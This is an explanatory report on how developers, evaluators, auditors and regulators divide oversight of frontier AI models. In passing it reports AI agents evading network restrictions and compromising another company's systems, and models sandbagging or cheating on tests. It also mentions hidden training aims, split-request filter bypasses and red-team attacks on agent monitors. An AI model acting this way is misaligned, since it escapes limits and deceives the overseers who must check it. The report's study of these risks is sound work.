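# How oversight of frontier AI is divided among developers, auditors and regulators

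## Who oversees frontier AI, and why is the work divided?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad range of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best.

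Overseeing these systems means finding out whether they could cause serious harm, and acting on the answer. Three layers of actors share the work, each with its own information, powers and duties. The first layer is the developers, the companies that train the models and decide on their use and release. The second is outside bodies that test models or check developers' claims, including non-profits such as METR, commercial firms, and state-backed testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The third is regulators, public authorities such as the European Union's AI Office that have legal power to require information, set duties or impose penalties.

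Governments fund the state institutes, but the institutes have mostly tested unreleased models by agreement with the developer, so for most purposes they belong with the outside evaluators.

### Evaluation, audit and supervision

An evaluation measures how a model behaves under specific test conditions. An evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

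An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a stated standard. If the developer has promised to run those hacking tasks before every release, with the model's safeguards switched off, an auditor would examine the test records, interview the staff who ran the tests and perhaps repeat some of them. An external evaluator, by contrast, needs no fixed standard. Brundage and colleagues add that a frontier AI audit must rest on deep, secure access to non-public information. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

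Supervision is continuing oversight backed by legal power. The usual model is the bank supervisor, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes that role work. The bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. At the top of that scale, the supervisor has the power to act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Unlike an auditor, who leaves after delivering an opinion, a supervisor stays and can later ask what the bank did in response.

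In 2023, outside checks on frontier models were voluntary and consisted mostly of evaluations. The UK and the United States each created a safety institute that November, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, but by the following spring many companies had still not given the institutes early access to their most advanced models. Legal duties came later. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks) and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *United States*, Tam's overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie, puts the first annual independent audits under Illinois law in 2028. At the federal level, the administration has mostly preferred voluntary measures, and several bills that would require audits have yet to pass.

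### What each actor has and lacks

How much an overseer can do depends on its information, expertise, independence, authority and time. The table shows the typical position in late 2026, though some bodies are stronger or weaker than this.

| | Information | Expertise | Independence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The most: models, logs, training records, staff | Deep on its own systems, thinner on effects outside | None from its own commercial interest | Can halt training, internal use and release | Sees problems first, but under pressure to launch |
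| **External evaluator** | What the developer grants, often only ordinary user access | Strong in testing, with few specialists to go round | Sells no rival model, but needs the developer's goodwill and sometimes its money | Can warn, and publish if the contract allows | A window that the developer largely sets |
| **External auditor** | Internal records within the agreed scope | Strong on evidence and method, uneven on the technology | A separate body, though the client may pay | Can give an adverse opinion | Periodic, with a report that trails the facts |
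| **Regulator** | What companies report and the law lets it demand | Scarce and hard to retain | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics | Legal orders and penalties, within its own borders | A lasting mandate and slow procedures |

The case for leaving oversight to developers is that their row looks the strongest. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons against doing so. First, developers do not fully understand how their systems will affect the outside world, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, developers profit from speed, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or approve early. Brundage and colleagues also cite pre-release testing by the British and American institutes as evidence that outsiders help, since it found safety problems that developers then fixed. The companies tested had volunteered, so these cases cannot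 show how much outsiders would find at a company that had not.

Full access does not guarantee quick understanding either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI got round network restrictions during internal training and testing. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

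Evaluators and auditors can be frank, but most of what they need belongs to the company they are examining. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any paying user, and that companies could influence the timing, scope and publication of more in-depth evaluations.

Regulators can compel companies to comply, but they must know what to ask for, and companies hold much of the technical expertise. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims.

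Brundage and colleagues doubt that a government could simply hire the experts and do everything itself, because public agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists at scale and to adapt as fast as the industry. They also see a danger in concentrating so much power over AI in one institution. The British institute is a partial counterexample to the first concern, since it shows that a state can build a capable testing body. But testing systems is different from regulating them, and governments that want to do both tend to set up two organisations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state office in New York will enforce the law while a university centre evaluates systems and helps to review companies' frameworks. Australia announced a similar pairing in November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026),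 a new regulator would enforce the rules and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge.

Government experts can also lose their independence. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the American institute, which has changed its name twice since 2023.

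### Delegation under unequal information

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the agent wants something slightly different and knows things the principal cannot easily observe.

Suppose releasing a model on schedule is worth 100 to a developer, but the model has a flaw with a one-in-five chance of causing harm worth 1,000 to other people. Only the developer's staff know about the flaw, and fixing it before release would forfeit the 100. The expected harm is 200, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if the company expects to pay for only a twentieth of any harm, its expected loss is 10, and it still expects to gain 90 by releasing.

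Outside checks can reveal the flaw, but that helps only if customers, investors or officials act on it. Liability or penalties can make the company bear more of the loss, and in this case it would have to bear more than half before waiting became the better choice. Liability and penalties depend a good deal on outside checks, because a regulator cannot penalize a company for a flaw it doesn't know about.

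Rosenbacke and colleagues describe frontier AI as a chain of dependence in which society relies on governments, governments on AI companies, boards on executives, and users on developers. At each link, the party that decides may know more than the party that depends on it. Adding an overseer creates another link. The overseer needs the company's cooperation to learn anything, and the public has little means of judging whether the overseer does its job well.

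Political scientists call that extra link a regulatory intermediary. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds this third party to the usual picture of regulation, which has only a rule-maker and a rule-taker. The intermediary may interpret the rules, help companies follow them, monitor compliance or report back on rules that do not work. Rule-makers use intermediaries to get what they lack or could supply themselves only at greater cost, such as access, specialist knowledge, independence or public trust.

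The arrangement is common outside AI. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which uses private auditors of imported food alongside its own inspectors and authorizes other private bodies to accredit those auditors. The arrangement doesn't need a contract either. A regulator can order companies to publish their safety rules and rely on researchers and campaigners to read them closely.

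*Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments face a "technical deficit" when they try to regulate AI directly. It proposes a market that would draw private investment into new oversight tools, within a framework meant to keep the arrangement democratically accountable. In the version that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, companies would buy oversight from private supervisors, which governments would license and supervise.

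Intermediaries have their own interests, however. One that depends on fees from the companies it checks may go easy on them. It may also press for rules that increase demand for its services. This second possibility is relevant to the case for private auditing, since *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR and other organisations that assess AI systems. That does not make the paper's argument wrong, and it also calls for public authorities to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

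### Building, checking and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the division of labour to three capacities: the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate, but only inside their borders. In their view, no structure connects these separately held capacities.

This rests on a demanding definition of control. On their account, control exists only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and where those people must answer for failing to act. They distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which concerns whether anyone can in fact monitor or shut down the system. Both are needed, because a working off switch doesn't protect anyone if no one has the authority to use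 it, and an official with that authority cannot stop a system that no longer responds to human control.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access like an employee's. This improves the ability to check the companies' work but leaves the authority to stop it unchanged, because neither company had described anyone outside it who could halt a training run or a release. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, makes much the same point, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

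*Who Can Say No?* argues from analogy with older institutions and does not test its proposals. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Its claim that nothing connects the three capacities goes too far for the European Union, where the AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, ask for corrective measures and fine developers. The claim is closer to the truth for the United States, where bills before Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none is law.

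Legal authority does not guarantee effective oversight either, as the paper's own example of Credit Suisse shows. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and had raised concerns for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### One model from training to update

A fictional model, Larch, shows where each layer could step in.

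The developer trains Larch from January to April. It chooses the data, tests intermediate versions and can end the run on any day. An outside evaluator sees this stage only if it already works inside the company. The regulator may have the company's published safety framework but probably knows nothing about Larch.

In May the company's own engineers begin using Larch to write and run code. This internal deployment carries risk even before customers use the model. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were being trained and tested internally compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. If Larch sent a password to an outside server while looking for a piece of software, the developer could cut off its access within minutes. Evaluators could investigate if the developer called them in. A regulator would hear about it only if the event met the legal definition of a reportable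 incident, and the report could take up to 15 days in California and, from January 2027, up to 72 hours in New York.

The developer plans to release its model, Larch, in July. An outside evaluator has three weeks with a nearly finished version and finds that it will help with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. The developer adds a filter. An outside auditor checks whether the company ran every test it committed to in its framework, and whether the executive who approved the launch had seen the evaluator's finding. Both outsiders report to the developer, which sets the release date. After the launch, a regulator can demand documents or open an investigation, as far as its statute allows.

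In September the developer gives Larch a web browser, lets it work unattended for a day at a time and loosens the filter because customers have complained about refusals. The auditor's report, published the same month, describes the July version. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, and they warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Unless a contract or a law requires a new review after such a change, users will be the first outsiders to examine the September version.

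## What can developers check about themselves?

In the Larch example, users were the first outsiders to examine the September version, but the developer's own staff would already have worked with it for some time. The main argument for internal checks is that staff have more information than outsiders and can respond faster. The objection is that the checkers work for the company that wants to launch.

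Developers can manage this conflict in two main ways. They can write a safety framework, which sets out in advance how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous. They can also separate the people who build a model from the people who challenge its release.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous (the capability threshold) and tests for it (the evaluation). If the model has the ability, or might have it, the developer must put certain protections in place (the required safeguards) before deciding whether to go ahead. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

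OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, sorts the risk of cyberattacks into three tiers. A model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of proxy tests for this ability, with a warning score fixed in advance. A low score can help rule the ability out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and reaches a "holistic judgment". OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

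Whether a model passes a developer's own checks depends largely on how much risk the developer considers acceptable. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it gives no figure for the probability of such an incident at which the company would refuse to launch.

The document also deals mainly with models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight. Outside experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

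### Three lines and a board

Banks and other high-risk businesses often organise internal oversight in three lines. The people who build and run the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk function that advises them and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which is independent of the other two and tests whether they do what they claim. The board receives reports from all three.

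OpenAI has only part of this structure on paper. Its own rules for the most serious risks are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant passages:

- **The builders and their executives.** The company compiles one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, so it holds the authority to stop a release.
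- **The risk function.** A Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends what to do next. It has no veto, and leadership can decide without its participation.
- **Internal audit.** The framework does not mention one. Internal auditors would in any case normally report problems rather than halt a launch themselves.
- **The board.** Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course.

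The recognised power to stop a release therefore belongs to the executives and, above them, the board committee. The committee can use that power only if its directors learn of a problem in time, and most of what they learn comes from the executives they oversee. The Future of Life Institute's panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

Other companies divide these roles differently. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. The officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw the company's compliance with the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer counted as one of the decision-makers or one of the people who challenge them. The panel for the Future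 of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-rating organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one for which it made an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

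The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The table gives the scores for seven of the twelve companies.

| Company | Overall | Board-level risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
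| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for board-level oversight, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Commitments to external audit were more common but often narrow. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of its compliance with the framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show that the company had followed its own procedures, but not that those procedures had made the model safe. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

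These scores rate written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without publishing the usual report on them. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a possible conflict of interest in the scoring.

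The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, so it is fairer to compare a company's 18% with the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion. That company would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the actual median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of the governance gap by adopting long-established practices from other industries. Methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented.

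### Changes that companies do not point out

Readers can use a published framework to hold a company to its commitments only if they can tell when those commitments change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often readers could tell from the companies' own explanations.

Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements that companies published with them. Seven companies had issued more than one version. For twelve of their revisions, Zhu matched each old commitment with its counterpart in the new text and looked for additions. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that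 this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The new texts were all public, so readers could find a "silent" change, but only by comparing the two versions themselves.

Four of the twelve revisions, all by xAI, came with no explanation. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly identified 140 of these, named only the general area of another 134, and did not mention the remaining 118. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups; the unmentioned changes alone make up 30%.

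Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. They clearly identified 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment and 30% of those that weakened, removed or moved one. They left about the same share of each group entirely unmentioned. Most of the difference came from weakened commitments that companies described only vaguely.

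Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

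The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the independent checks. The models' coding matched the final coding closely on what had changed, but less closely on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives and has no comparable figure for other industries.

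One remedy is to publish a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion, as Anthropic already does for most of its revisions. For the revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, whereas the company's written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. Under current rules in California and the EU, companies must give a justification or a general account of the changes, which they can do without listing them.

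### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of the largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes. The company's explanation did not mention 27 of them, but Anthropic did announce the most consequential change and explain it at length.

The change concerned what the company would do if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.2, it made a more specific promise. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of security protections, Anthropic would pause the training until it had put those protections in place and established that they were sufficient.

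Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment, as needed, when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take now appear separately, as recommendations.

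The company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It also said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. Stelling and colleagues note two arguments for flexibility: overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, and fixed thresholds can put a cautious company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards.

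The second argument has some force. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from its pause and removes only a fifth of the danger. But if all five reason this way, none pauses and all of the danger remains. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar worry about any rule that depends on what competitors do, because one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to lower its own. Version 2.2 already contained such a rule, which allowed Anthropic to reduce its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

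Critics object that a company can rewrite its own rules when they start to constrain it. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost", and the panel called on Anthropic to reverse the change. It still gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of the nine companies it assessed.

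The timing of the change supports both sides. Anthropic revised the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it wasn't excusing a breach there. But it also gave up the promise before having to keep it in the most demanding cases. Revising the policy openly was better than doing so silently, because outsiders could see what had been removed and argue about it, although they couldn't prevent it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's own board had to approve changes to the policy. The company also consulted its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

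### Adding an internal auditor

Internal checks probably work best against failures that nobody in the company wants, such as a skipped test or an alert that nobody followed up, because staff have the information to find these problems and little reason to leave them alone. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, engineers saw early signs but understood them only after an audit. So even a company that has the information may need someone whose job is to examine it.

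The conflict of interest matters more when everyone understands the risk but reducing it would delay a profitable launch, because the people who decide whether to delay are usually also responsible for the company's commercial success.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose strengthening the third line, internal audit. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve an audit plan based on the company's main risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are already expected to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but they can decide how to organise it.

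The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it and the developer's governance. They would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attacks. They would also check whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice, and whether the right people made each decision with the right information.

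Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company can have good procedures on paper and poor security in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

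Choosing an auditor involves a similar compromise. In-house auditors know the company and can keep sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An external firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to secrets that could be dangerous if they leaked, and it may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, although this takes more coordination and can blur responsibility for the findings.

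Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. At an AI developer, the findings could be out of date well before the next audit, but more frequent audits would take time from the engineers and safety staff who manage the risks. The paper suggests keeping yearly audits for governance and adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated checks could run continuously on logs and access controls, but someone would have to audit those tools too.

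Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Unrestricted access is harder to accept for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model. But an auditor who cannot interview staff or read incident records can confirm that a control exists but not that anyone uses it. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. If the company still withholds important evidence, the auditor should state that the audit provides only limited assurance.

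The proposal draws on experience in other industries, and the paper reports no trial of the complete arrangement at a frontier AI company. The paper also leaves open how internal auditors should share the work with safety teams, external evaluators and the board. Internal audit would do little about the problem that version 3.0 raised, because an auditor could tell the board that the company had broken a promise to pause but could not stop the board from removing the promise.

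## What do external auditors examine, and what access do they need?

External auditors do not report to the executives whose decisions they check, but they start with far less information than the company's own staff. How much more they need, and what kind, depends on the claim they are checking. A developer might claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that its product's safeguards work, or that its managers followed their own rules.

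### The model, the product and the company

Auditors can examine a model on its own, meaning the trained network without the filters and monitoring that surround it in a finished product. They can verify claims about how it performed on a particular test. If the developer of Larch, the fictional model from earlier, reports that it completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, an auditor can rerun the tasks and compare the results. But testing cannot prove that Larch is incapable of a serious attack. It may have failed the other 88 tasks because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

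The finished product also includes filters, the tools the model can use and the software that monitors for misuse. Auditors can check whether a filter stops a list of known attacks. They can also show that new attacks are possible by finding one, but they can't confirm that nobody will ever find one. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. If the testers had found nothing, they would have shown only that one or two skilled people could not break the monitoring in three weeks.

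Auditors can also examine the company's decisions. They can use records to find out whether it ran the tests it had promised, who approved the launch and what that person knew at the time, but they cannot tell from those records what the same person will do next year if a rival is about to launch first.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and governance, because a sound judgement about one part can be misleading about the rest. For example, a public chatbot might pass every test while the company uses a more capable, less restricted version internally to write code. They also want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

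METR has tried a narrower version of this company-wide approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that work inside the companies.

### What each kind of access reveals

The table runs from the access that any customer has to the access that companies guard most closely. The faults are illustrations.

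| Access | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The model helps with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into innocent-looking pieces |
| Queries with the safeguards switched off | The model can carry out the whole attack, and only a filter stands in the way |
| The model's written reasoning | The model passed a test by cheating, or noticed that it was a test |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) | The model gives a false answer that looks honest, but its activations resemble those of a lie |
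| Weights and training data | Training taught the model a hidden aim that it does not reveal in conversation |
| Logs and internal records | The company skipped a test it had promised to run |
| Staff interviews | The company ran the test, but after executives had already decided to launch |

An auditor does not always need to go through these in order. An auditor checking whether an executive saw a warning needs emails and interviews, and the model's weights would not help.

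METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how useful a model's reasoning can be to auditors. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI-assisted review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR then asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though that added confidence depended on how reliable the answers were.

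Some experimental evidence also supports giving auditors deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. Because this was a single exercise, we can't infer from it how often queries alone would fail.

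Auditors also need enough time and the freedom to choose their own questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report.

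Companies also limit access because they fear leaks, and attackers have targeted auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

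### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access could make up for it with more data or computing power, whereas debates about auditing often treat access as all that matters.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called "probes", to act as auditors. They varied how much access each probe had to the internals of the model it was auditing, how many queries or responses it had to work with, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

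The first task was to measure unfairness, defined as the difference in a model's average prediction between two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models that make yes-or-no predictions and used probes to estimate this gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them already has the necessary information.

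In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor had asked about. A lender, for example, might hide a discriminatory decision by sending the auditor the answer for another applicant. The researchers scored how well the probes detected these substitutions across 1,500 small models, using a standard measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

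Probes given only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes classified whether a reply was a lie, after training on replies from models that had sometimes been told to deceive the user. Access to the model's internal layers improved the scores here too. With 3,000 example conversations and no internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added very little for most of the models.

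The same probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer than it normally would, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit the details of one kind of lie too closely. An auditor who relied on such a probe could be confident in its results and still miss unfamiliar kinds of lies.

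Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. A company that refuses to reveal its model's inner workings could offer an auditor more queries instead. That would be an adequate substitute in a fairness audit, but it would help little if the company might falsify its answers.

The exact numbers may not carry over to frontier models. The first two tasks used tiny models and synthetic data, and the third used a benchmark rather than a real audit. A better method than these probes might also get more out of the same resources. None of the tasks tested the value of weights, internal records or interviews, which an audit of a company's decisions depends on.

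### How far the auditor has to trust the company

A developer that cheats could mislead any audit that relies on material from the company. Brundage and colleagues address this problem with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels do not rate the model's safety, so a very thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is reckless.

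At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. If AAL-1 auditors examined Larch, they might run their own tests but accept the company's word that the version they tested was the one customers would use.

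At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They might read the original test logs instead of a summary and ask which other models staff use. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 auditors would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. For Larch, that might mean confirming that it had not swapped the model or hidden a training run. Neither level is yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make both feasible.

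Each step up therefore requires more access, more scepticism and usually more time, because checking claims independently takes longer than accepting them. For now, no audit can assure the public that a determined developer has not deceived its auditors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its systems is acceptable. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, and these reviews are among the best-documented examples of outsiders checking a frontier developer's reasoning.

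Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims to support the conclusion that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that the company has considered the right threats. An outside reviewer can therefore challenge one claim and ask how much of the conclusion still holds without it.

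METR's first review in this series covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the work of Anthropic or its customers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and its internal review of it, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

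The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad intentions, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would.

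METR was more critical in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work by itself.

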